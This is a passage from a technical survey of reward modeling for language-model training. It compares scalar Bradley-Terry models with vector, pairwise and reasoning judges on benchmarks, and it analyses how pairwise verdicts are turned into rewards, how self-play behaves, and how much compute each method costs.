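Neither RewardBench nor RewardBench 2 contains preference cycles, so a scalar reward could score 100% on either, and the gains in accuracy cannot come from handling cycles.

The number of parameters is an unlikely explanation too, because each extra output adds only a few thousand weights to a model with billions. The vector output may change how the model learns. The length-1 constraint limits how far scores can grow, and separate planes may help the model learn different aspects of quality. A scalar model might get similar benefits from a different loss or an intermediate layer, but neither team tested this.

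HRC's scalar and vector parts are separate, so each can be examined on its own. The vector part, which Huang and colleagues call cyclic, fits that description only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, some responses score higher than others against the average response, so the vector part contains an ordinary ranking. In the Gemma-2B model, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half as long as an individual vector. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector part may capture some of the ranking.

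The DSPPO schedule also provides an accidental test of the vector part. In round $t$, it uses

$$s_t = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\right) s_{\text{scalar}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\right) s_{\text{vector}}$$

In the first round, the scalar part has a weight of 2 and the vector part a weight of 0, so the policy trains on a purely scalar reward. Removing the vector part did no visible harm. After that round, the policy's length-controlled win rate was 40.33% with the 2B reward model and 39.84% with the 8B one, compared with 39.72% and 38.58% for plain SPPO with both parts of HRC. Ordinary BT reached 37.35% and 38.85%.

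Reversing the schedule, so that training begins with only the vector part, lowered the third-round result for the 8B reward model from 41.90% to 38.66%. Weighting the two parts equally throughout training gave 40.62%. The differences are small and may be partly noise, but they suggest that the scalar part accounts for most of the performance. The vector part may still help train the reward model, in which case a developer could discard it before training the policy.

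The largest reported gain for a vector-based reward comes from *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO and a BT reward, and separately with a GRPO variant that uses a GPM. In each plane, the variant measures how far each response beats the rest of its group and normalizes the results. It then adds up the planes using the prompt's weights. If one plane begins to dominate, a controller reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

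After three passes over the prompts, the length-controlled win rate was 56.51% with the 8B GPM and 41.92% with BT. The GPM policy wrote shorter responses, averaging 1,600 tokens against 1,893, so a preference for length cannot explain the gap. It also scored higher on MT-Bench, at 8.33 against 7.69. On the second version of Arena-Hard, the two policies' win rates were only 1.3% and 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts.

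The comparison somewhat overstates the GPM's advantage, because the BT policy was already getting worse by the third pass, while the controller prevented a similar decline in the GPM policy. Without the controller, the GPM result would have been 3.67 points lower but still almost 11 points ahead.

Umer and colleagues also varied the number of planes. With one plane, which is enough to represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the win rate was 44.21%, only 2.3 points above BT. With three planes it was 56.51%. Normalizing all the planes together lowered the win rate by about 4 points and increased the average length to 2,104 tokens. The ability to represent a simple cycle therefore accounts for little of the gain, most of which depends on having several separate measures of quality.

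Averaging over the group also removes much of the information about cycles. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each response beats one rival by 0.87 and loses to the other by 0.87, so all three average zero and the policy learns nothing from the cycle. The obvious control would be three scalar rewards for different aspects of quality, normalized separately and added together. Their sum cannot represent a cycle, but it would protect equally well against one aspect taking over. Umer and colleagues did not include this baseline, so their result supports using several rewards more clearly than replacing scalars with vectors.

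## Comparing scalar rewards with pairwise and generative judges on benchmarks

Unlike general preference models, pairwise preference models and most generative judges take both responses as input together, and many generative judges also write an analysis before the verdict. Published comparisons often confound these differences with differences in model size, base model and training data. The most informative tests change one of these factors and hold the rest fixed.

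### Reading both responses together

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a BT model and a pairwise preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same mixture of public preference data. The pairwise model reads both responses and predicts the letter A or B. It estimates the probability that the first response is preferred as $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities it gives the two letters. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

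| Section | BT model | Pairwise model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | −1.1 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 65.8 | +0.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.7 | +1.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 | +8.3 |
| Average | 84.7 | 87.1 | +2.4 |

Almost all of the pairwise model's lead comes from the reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code. The two models were trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The section is also flawed because, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, correct solutions to RewardBench math problems often put the final result in a box, while incorrect ones put it after an "Answer" heading. A model that reads both solutions at once may find this cue easier to use, so part of the 8.3 points could come from formatting.

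Dong and colleagues still used the BT model to train their policy. With it, ranking $n$ responses takes only $n$ calls, and a length penalty is easy to subtract from the scalar reward. They also judged it good enough for tasks other than reasoning.

Reading two responses together should help most when they are nearly identical. A scalar model scores each response separately, so it can reliably detect a one-word error only if the error changes the score by more than the noise in the two scores. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, the error changed the score by only 0.01.

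Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, offer another way to measure the benefit. Their benchmark contains responses of about 3,000 tokens on average, and in four of its five parts a judge must prefer one good response to three worse ones. They ran six commercial language models in two modes, choosing among all the responses at once or scoring each response alone. For five of the models, scoring alone lowered accuracy by 20 to 40 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. (The sixth, Claude Opus 4, has a published average that does not match its scores on the parts.)

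These gaps overstate the benefit of reading responses together. A language model that writes a score often gives several responses the same one, and Huang and colleagues count a tie with the good response as an error. A scalar head outputs a decimal number, so it almost never produces ties. The result is therefore evidence against asking a general model for marks out of ten, but much weaker evidence against trained scalar models.

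### Writing an analysis first

A scalar model computes its score in a single pass through the network, which limits how much checking it can do. To find the error in a proof, it would have to redo the relevant steps within that pass. A generative judge can solve the problem first, write down intermediate results and compare each response with its own solution.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect by training one Qwen3-8B model to judge in two modes. In fast mode, it reads both responses and immediately outputs A or B. In slow mode, it writes an analysis first. They describe the fast mode as scalar-style, but it is a pairwise judge. Because both modes read the two responses together, the comparison measures the effect of written reasoning, not of joint reading.

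Reasoning raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.9% on RewardBench, from 80.3% to 88.2% on RM-Bench and from 65.1% to 72.4% on JudgeBench. These gains include the effect of reinforcement learning that targeted the reasoning mode. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 25.7% of the verdicts but introduced errors in another 18.1% that were right without it. Reasoning also raised the time per verdict from 0.12 seconds to 27 seconds, a factor of 230.

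The comparison depends heavily on the type of question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares its scalar models with language models on JudgeBench, including OpenAI's o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
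| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (scalar) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |

More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's accuracy by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by less than five on knowledge. Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that the judge never learned. The scalar model leads by nine points on knowledge and is about level on math.

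The averages exaggerate o3-mini's lead because they weight the four sections equally. The percentages fit sections of 154, 98, 56 and 42 pairs, so o3-mini judged 283 of the 350 pairs correctly and the scalar model 275, a lead of 2.3 points instead of 6.2. But JudgeBench's rule for contradictory verdicts is stricter for o3-mini than for a scalar model, which cannot produce them.

The kind of analysis a judge writes also matters. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges from Qwen3-8B-Base to write two styles of analysis. A "breadth" analysis covers many criteria, such as accuracy, tone and clarity. In a "depth" analysis, the judge first solves the task, then evaluates the responses against its solution. They then regrouped five benchmarks into questions of preference and questions of correctness.

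| Style of analysis | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Both, depending on the task | 72.6 | 78.7 |

A long list of criteria made the judge almost five points worse at recognizing correct answers. Presumably a wrong answer can still get a high total score by doing well on tone, clarity and completeness.

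A judge's written analysis also may not determine its verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same responses. The judge's critique missed the main human objections in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning. A verdict has only two possible values, so training that rewards correct verdicts also rewards lucky guesses. Some of these critiques may be sound but different from the human ones. Still, a developer should not treat a judge's explanation as evidence that its verdict is right.

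Training a judge to reason is harder than training a BT model. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) compared a BT model, a pairwise model without reasoning, and generative judges on the same data from three tasks, each with 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs. They report that the usual reinforcement learning methods for judges were often unstable and frequently produced worse results than the BT model, which was more consistent.

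Their own method keeps the reasoning but returns to the BT formula. The model writes its thoughts about one response, and then a prompt asks whether the response is good. The probability $p$ of the answer "Yes" is the score, and the first response wins with probability

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2} = \sigma(\log p_1 - \log p_2)$$

This is a BT model with the reward $\log p$. Training gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly, whereas the usual methods weight all pairs equally. Feng and colleagues found that this method consistently outperformed earlier ways of training generative judges. A judge can therefore write out its reasoning without reading the two responses together, and still return one number per response.

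### Position bias

A judge that reads both responses together can prefer one because of where it appears, an error that scalar models cannot make. Suppose a judge's log-odds favor the better response by $d$, and the judge adds $b$ to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The better response then wins with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when it is first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it is second.

| Quality gap $d$ | Bias $b$ | Better response first | Better response second | Average |
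|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% |

When the quality gap $d$ is large, position bias changes the judge's confidence but not its verdict. When $d$ is smaller than the bias $b$, the judge picks whichever response is first. Position bias therefore causes the most errors on close pairs, which are common in reinforcement learning because all the responses to a prompt come from the same model. When Xu and colleagues tested closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were stable on only about a quarter of the instructions.

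Averaging the two orders gives the right verdict in both rows of the table, but it requires a second call. It works as long as the bias is the same size in both orders. Dong and colleagues randomized the order of the responses in their training data, so that position carried no information about the label. This keeps the model from learning a position bias from the data, but it doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

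How a benchmark treats the two orders also changes the score. JudgeBench's official rule would count the second pair in the table as an error because the verdicts disagree, while scoring each order separately would give half a point. Wu and colleagues' breakdown of JudgeBench covers 700 verdicts on 350 pairs, which suggests they scored the orders separately. Under the official rule, a judge that guesses gets 25%, so the 42.0% that Liu and colleagues list for J1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter generative judge, is better than guessing, although the same score would be worse than guessing for a scalar model.

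### How much data and the base model change a scalar score

Scalar models have improved a lot without a change in design. Wu and colleagues list scores for two of about the same size. The earlier Skywork model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 93.1 on RewardBench, 72.1 on RM-Bench and 62.9 on JudgeBench. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 93.7, 82.6 and 73.4. Better data and a different base model added about ten points on each of the two harder benchmarks, more than either joint reading or written reasoning added to an average score in the matched tests.

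Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 models with the ordinary BT loss on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million public ones. People checked a small part of the data, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. When reward models' scores contradicted an existing label, the final label came from the language models.

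Pairwise judges thus helped to create these scalar models by providing side-by-side comparisons as training labels. Those comparisons are slow, but the resulting models score each response alone and quickly. For many developers, labeling training data will be a better use of an expensive judge than calling it throughout reinforcement learning.

Checking the labels mattered more than the number of pairs. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. Later, 290,000 checked pairs were enough to train a model that outscored the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Letting language models filter the data without human examples added only 0.1 points to the average benchmark score.

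Liu and colleagues also varied how people checked the data. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Those who also had notes on what a good response to each prompt needed raised it to 72.1, and those who had search engines and other tools as well raised it to 74.2. Each group of labels covered a different sample of pairs, and differences between samples could account for up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be noise.

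With the data fixed, the average score over seven benchmarks rose with model size, from 70.9 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 79.3 for the 8-billion one, and from 72.3 for the 1-billion Llama model to 85.8 for the 8-billion one. At 8 billion parameters, Llama scored 6.5 points higher than Qwen3.

Part of this success may be specific to the benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 84.1, while a scalar model that Malik and colleagues trained from the same Llama model scored 72.8. On Long-form RewardBench, which came out later, both scored 71.5.

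### Better objectives for a scalar model

A developer can also improve a scalar model by changing its loss or its final layer. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a second output to a BT model and trained it to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity by regression. Both outputs use the same internal representation of the response, so training on the ratings also changes the representation used to compute the scalar score. After training, the developer can ignore the second output and use the single score as usual.

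With Gemma-2B as the base model, this raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 72.8 with 400,000 preference pairs and from 64.2 to 71.0 with 40,000. Zhang and colleagues added rated responses that the plain BT model did not have, so the gain comes from the extra data as well as the extra objective. The method is still useful to a developer who has ratings.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) needed no extra data in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their model represents each response as a set of non-negative factors and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Training pushes most of the factors and weights towards zero, which discourages the model from relying on incidental features such as length. With 40,000 training pairs, Gemma-2B's RewardBench average rose from 64.5 to 72.5. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response is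 longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

These gains, which range from 4.6 to 8.0 points, all exceed the pairwise model's overall lead of 2.4 points in Dong and colleagues' test, though none matches its 8.3-point lead on reasoning. A new judge that beats a plain BT baseline by a few points may therefore not beat an improved BT model. But such gains shrink as the models get stronger. Duan and colleagues' method raised the earlier Skywork model's score from 93.1 to 93.6. Liu and colleagues found that, among reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, every version with a modified loss had a lower average over their benchmarks than the ordinary BT version.

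### Reading a leaderboard

Leaderboards compare finished models, which helps in choosing one but does little to explain why it scored highest. The scores also need checking. For the earlier Skywork model on RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues report 64.7, while Wu and colleagues report 72.1. The lower figure is suspect because it includes a lower score on easy pairs than on normal ones, which happens for no other model in that table. Using 64.7 as the baseline would increase the ten-point improvement on RM-Bench to 18 points.

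RewardBench 2 scores are especially easy to misread because they depend on the test format. The earlier Skywork model scores 71.8 in the official format, where most items have one correct response and three wrong ones. It scores 79.7 when Zhang, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into pairs. Wang and colleagues report 79.1, apparently because they also used pairs.

The best published scalar score on the official scale is 86.5, from an experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The standard version scored 84.1. In the same 2025 table, a rubric-based generative judge with 72 billion parameters scored 82.1, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5.

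The generative models have since moved ahead. On the pairwise scale, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 92.1 and Gemini 3 Flash 91.1, and *JudgeProfile* reports about 94 for both Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B. None of these comparisons tested Skywork-Reward-V2 on pairs, but it would score about 89 if its error rate fell in the same proportion as the earlier model's. By this rough estimate, the best general models lead this 8-billion-parameter scalar model by a few points, but they use far more computation per verdict.

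Among small models, scalar rewards remain competitive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge scored 77.5 on the RewardBench 2 pairs, two points below the earlier Skywork model, but led it by ten points on RM-Bench. With reasoning, Wu and colleagues' judge leads the Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which has the same base model, by 5.6 points on RM-Bench but trails it by 1.8 on RewardBench and 1.0 on JudgeBench. Wu and colleagues' judge used only 20,000 training examples, so reasoning may substitute for data when good labels are scarce.

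Wang and colleagues conclude that scalar models are better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but that generative ones gain more from size. Over seven benchmarks, the best 8-billion scalar model averaged 68.7, and a 70-billion one averaged 71.8. Three generative judges averaged between 57.6 and 63.4 at 7 billion parameters and between 70.1 and 73.0 at 32 billion. (The published average for the best 7-billion judge is 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4.)

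The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The large scalar model came from a different team with different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The generative judges' base models, with no training as judges, improved from 52.1 to 66.7 between the two sizes, which is more than any of the three trained judges gained. The 7-billion-parameter base model was a poor judge. Scalar models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series also improved substantially with size.

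Huang and colleagues report that on long text, scalar models lead overall and generative models lead on reasoning. Overall, a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 74.9 and GPT-4.1 scores 74.6, a difference far too small to be meaningful with about 1,600 prompts. On the mathematical questions, the six generative models average 77.6% and the 16 scalar models average 70.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 90.2%, accounts for a good part of that difference. The other five range from 70.3% to 80.1%, and the best scalar model, at 78.7%, beats four of the six generative models.

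To find out what goes wrong when judging long responses, Huang and colleagues inserted a single false or harmful statement into one response of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and a harmless equivalent into the other. GPT-4o became less accurate as the text grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle most often. The earlier Skywork model was less affected by length but was most accurate when the error came near the end. So a judge that reads both responses together should be better at spotting a small difference, but it can lose that advantage when both are long.

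The table collects the main comparisons. A positive gap favors the option named first.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise against BT (Dong and colleagues) | Base model and data | RewardBench +2.4; its reasoning section +8.3 |
| Reasoning against an immediate verdict, both pairwise (Wu and colleagues) | The model itself | RewardBench +4.4; RM-Bench +7.9; JudgeBench +7.3 |
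| Reasoning judge against Skywork-Reward-V2, both on Qwen3-8B (Wu and colleagues) | Base model | RewardBench −1.8; RM-Bench +5.6; JudgeBench −1.0 |
| Newer against earlier Skywork scalar model (Wu and colleagues) | Design and approximate size | RewardBench +0.6; RM-Bench +10.5; JudgeBench +10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B against Qwen3-8B as the base of a scalar model (Liu and colleagues) | Design, data and approximate size | Average of seven benchmarks +6.5 |
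| BT with regression against plain BT, Gemma-2B (Zhang and colleagues) | Base model and preference pairs, but not ratings | RewardBench +4.6 to +6.8 |
| BT with non-negative factors against plain BT, Gemma-2B and 40,000 pairs (Duan and colleagues) | Base model and data | RewardBench +8.0 |
| Best scalar against best generative judge at 7 to 8 billion parameters (Wang and colleagues) | Approximate size | Average of seven benchmarks +5.2 |
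| Best scalar against best generative judge on long text (Huang and colleagues) | Only the benchmark | Overall +0.3; reasoning −11.5 |

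## Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards, and what it costs

Before PPO or GRPO can use a pairwise judge, the developer has to convert its verdicts into one reward for each response. The conversion method determines how many times the judge must run. It also sets the differences in reward between responses, which affect what the policy learns.

### Converting the verdicts on four responses

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, and a generative judge compares each pair eight times. The judge picks A over B seven times, B over C six times, and C over A five times. It picks each of A, B and C over D all eight times. The majority verdicts therefore form a cycle among A, B and C.

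The usual method has the judge compare each of these responses with one reference response, rather than with each other. In Wang and colleagues' *RRC*, the policy writes this extra response by greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token. The reward is the probability the judge gives to the token that names the sampled response as the winner. For A, B, C and D, these probabilities might be 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

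This method works poorly when the judge reasons first, because the analysis usually settles the verdict and pushes the token's probability close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues tested a judge that reads a single response and writes a quality label, and found that 88% of its probabilities after reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9. If A, B and C all score about 0.99 against the reference, the policy cannot learn which of them is best.

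A second method counts wins within the group:

$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if $y_i$ wins the comparison and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ cancels out in GRPO unless the developer adds another reward, such as one for correct formatting. A, B and C each win twice and D never wins, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie.

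Averaging the vote shares keeps more information. A wins 75% of its votes against the other three responses, B and C win 62.5%, and D wins none. Umer and colleagues similarly average a GPM's scores over the group, and show that with one plane of fixed weight, their algorithm is ordinary GRPO with this average as the reward. Even a model that can represent cycles may therefore give the policy only one number per response.

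The developer can also count each response's wins against a fixed set of other responses, called anchors. Wang and colleagues generate the anchors from a reference policy before training. With four anchors, A and C might each beat three, B two and D none.

The last method removes the cycle by using the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts one vote on A and B, two on B and C, and five on C and A, for a total of eight. The ranking B, C, A, D would contradict 12, and C, A, B, D would contradict 10. Each response's reward is the number of responses ranked below it. With a single vote per pair, all three rankings would contradict one vote, so the choice among them would be arbitrary.

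| Conversion | Rewards of A, B, C, D | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating one reference | 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.18, 0, 0.39, −1.57 |
| Wins within the group | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Average vote share within the group | 0.75, 0.625, 0.625, 0 | 0.85, 0.43, 0.43, −1.71 |
| Wins against four anchors | 3, 2, 3, 0 | 0.82, 0, 0.82, −1.63 |
| Kemeny ranking | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

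The same judge's verdicts can thus make C more or less likely, depending on how they are converted into rewards. The Kemeny ranking gives A the highest advantage and C a negative one, although the judge preferred C to A in five of eight votes.

Wang and colleagues are only partly right that win counts also reflect how much better one response is than another. If the verdicts contain no cycle, four responses always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are almost identical in quality or far apart. Noisy single votes preserve some information about margins on average, because the weaker response sometimes wins when a pair is close. Majority voting removes most of that noise, leaving little more than the ranks.

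### Self-play and the Nash equilibrium

Counting wins within the group estimates how often a response beats the policy's own output. This win rate against the current policy $\pi$ is

$$w_\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Training on it is called self-play. Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, and SPPO are both designed to reach a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Researchers have also used SPPO to train policies with a GPM.

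The win rate is a scalar, but it changes as the policy changes. In rock-paper-scissors, with a tie counting as half a win, the rewards are:

| Policy's mix of rock, scissors, paper | Reward of rock | Reward of scissors | Reward of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| One third each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy that favors rock learns to play more paper. Once paper is common, scissors has the highest reward. Only the equal mix gives every move the same reward, so it is the only policy in self-play with no higher-reward move to shift toward. It is also the Nash equilibrium, since any policy that always plays one move loses every time to another move.

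No fixed scalar reward produces this result reliably. If one move has the highest reward, the best policy without a KL penalty always plays it. A BT model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives all three moves the same score, so KL-penalized training leaves the reference model's mix unchanged. If that mix is 50% rock, 25% scissors and 25% paper, a policy that always plays paper has a 62.5% win rate against it, counting ties as half a win.

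Self-play does not always settle at the equilibrium either. A standard update multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta w_\pi(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In rock-paper-scissors, the product of the three probabilities is highest at the equal mix, and an update from any other mix lowers it, so the policy spirals outwards. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference can counteract this drift.

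*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why GRPO has the same difficulty. Wins within a group have a fixed total, so one response can gain only at the expense of the others. The paper proves that GRPO without division by the standard deviation then acts as self-play in a zero-sum game, and that its update is not in general the gradient of any objective.

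This also makes training harder to monitor. In a group of four with no ties, the average number of wins is always 1.5, however much the policy improves. A developer who uses win counts must measure progress separately, for example by comparing the policy with a fixed baseline.

If one response beats every other, self-play's equilibrium policy always gives that response, and so does a policy trained without a KL penalty on any scalar reward that ranks it first. Self-play can still help when a BT fit ranks the wrong response first, as in the color example, where self-play would choose blue. Otherwise, its advantage depends on stable cycles among the best responses, which were rare in the tests of language-model judges.

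### Counting the calls

The compute needed to turn pairwise verdicts into rewards depends mainly on the number of comparisons. Comparing all pairs among $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls, and comparing each response with $n$ anchors takes $mn$. The table gives the number of calls for 16 responses to one prompt.

| Method | One order | Both orders | One order, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 | – | – |
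| One reference response | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| Seeded knockout tournament | 30 | 60 | 240 |
| Three opponents for each new response | 42 | 84 | 336 |
| All pairs | 120 | 240 | 960 |
| Eight anchors | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |

Comparing every pair of 16 responses to a prompt in both orders, with eight votes each, would take 1,920 calls, or 120 times as many as a scalar model needs. In a training step with 128 prompts, even one vote per pair in one order would take 15,360 calls, compared with 2,048 for a scalar model.

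Wang and colleagues present anchors as requiring less computation than comparing all pairs, and say the computation for all pairs grows in proportion to $m \log m$, where $m$ is the number of responses. By their own formula, it grows with the square of $m$. Anchors save comparisons only if there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$ of them, so at most three for eight responses and seven for 16. Their main experiments use eight responses and eight anchors, so the anchor method needs 64 comparisons and the all-pairs method needs 28.

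Tournaments can reduce the number of comparisons further. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five formats on agents that plan trips using search and map tools. For each task, the policy produced eight attempts, and a judge compared them in pairs, in both orders. *ArenaRL* then converted the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards. The table counts each pair once and gives the trained policy's average win rate against a fixed baseline.

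| Format | Comparisons for eight attempts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt against one greedy attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system: three rounds against opponents with similar records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination with random pairings | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded format first compares every attempt with the greedy one to get a rough order. It then runs a knockout tournament in which the strongest attempts meet the weakest first, so two good ones are unlikely to meet early. It performed nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons, but the test had only 250 tasks, so a difference between two formats has a standard error of about four percentage points. The evidence is clearer that every format improved on the 16.4% win rate before reinforcement learning.

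*Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes a method that avoids waiting for the whole group by having the judge compare each response, as it finishes, with the best, median and worst of those already finished. Raw win rates would be unfair because some responses face stronger opponents than others. The method therefore fits a BT model to the verdicts and uses the fitted scores as rewards, so a developer who replaces a BT reward model with this pairwise judge still uses BT to produce scalar rewards.

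A judge can also compare several responses in one call, which reduces the number of calls but requires the judge to read much more text in each one. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train policies on such verdicts in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*.

### The RRC experiments

Wang and colleagues tested several ways of turning pairwise verdicts into rewards, with the same policy and training data. They trained scalar BT models and generative judges on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 human preferences, using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by GRPO on 7,500 prompts, with eight responses per prompt.

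The table shows results for a policy that reasons before it answers, but the reward models received only the final answers. WildBench gives scores out of 100 for responses to 1,024 real user requests, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, but the researchers replaced the benchmark's usual judge with newer OpenAI models, so the figures are not comparable with those from other studies.

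| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | WildBench, 8B | MATH-500, 8B | Hours, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar BT score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Token probability against one reference | 31.4 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| The same, without the judge's reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 | – |
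| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| The same, with eight votes and cycles removed | 37.8 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| The same, with eight votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

With token probabilities, the judge beat the scalar model on AlpacaEval 2 by only 0.9 points at 3B and 2.6 points at 8B. With win counts, it won by 5.9 and 5.5 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent policies is about 2.3 points, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. But win counts also beat scalar scores when the policy did not reason (33.1 against 27.6 with the 3B reward models) and when the policy was Qwen2.5-7B (33.2 against 27.8), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

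More judge calls did not always mean longer training. Eight anchors took less time than all pairs despite needing more than twice as many comparisons, and eight votes added only one or two hours. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge in parallel while the policy trained, which probably kept much of the judging from adding to the training time. Comparisons with anchors can also start as soon as a response is finished, whereas a comparison within the group has to wait for both responses. A developer with less spare hardware would probably see a larger slowdown.

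### Is it the judge or the conversion?

The RRC experiments do not show that a generative judge gives better rewards than a scalar model, because the two results being compared, 30.5 and 36.4, differ in both the judge and the conversion to rewards. Wang and colleagues never converted the scalar model's scores to ranks. Doing so would have needed no extra calls, since a scalar model's scores cannot form a cycle and counting each response's wins within the group just ranks the responses by score.

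Wang and colleagues also trained the generative judge, but not the scalar model, on HelpSteer3's written explanations of the preferences. This is a reasonable way to use a generative judge's abilities, but it means the two models learned from different data, even though the preference labels were the same.

The comparison between token probabilities and win counts is better controlled because both use the same judge. Win counts use more calls, so Wang and colleagues also gave the token-probability method as many calls as the ranking methods. With the 3B judge, it reached 32.8% when they combined the extra verdicts by majority vote and 30.1% when they averaged the probabilities. Win counts reached 36.4%, so extra calls alone do not explain the gain.

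Even so, these methods differ in two ways. Win counts discard the probabilities, and they compare each response with seven opponents instead of one. Wang and colleagues did not test the average probability of beating the other seven responses, which would have separated the two effects.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran part of the missing test for scalar models in *GOPO*. They used scalar reward models to train Qwen3 policies of three sizes, either with ordinary GRPO or with advantages set by rank, evenly spaced from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses on summarization and chat. At the end of training, the policy trained on ranks won 54% of comparisons on average, with a range of 49% to 59% depending on the model, task and sampling temperature.

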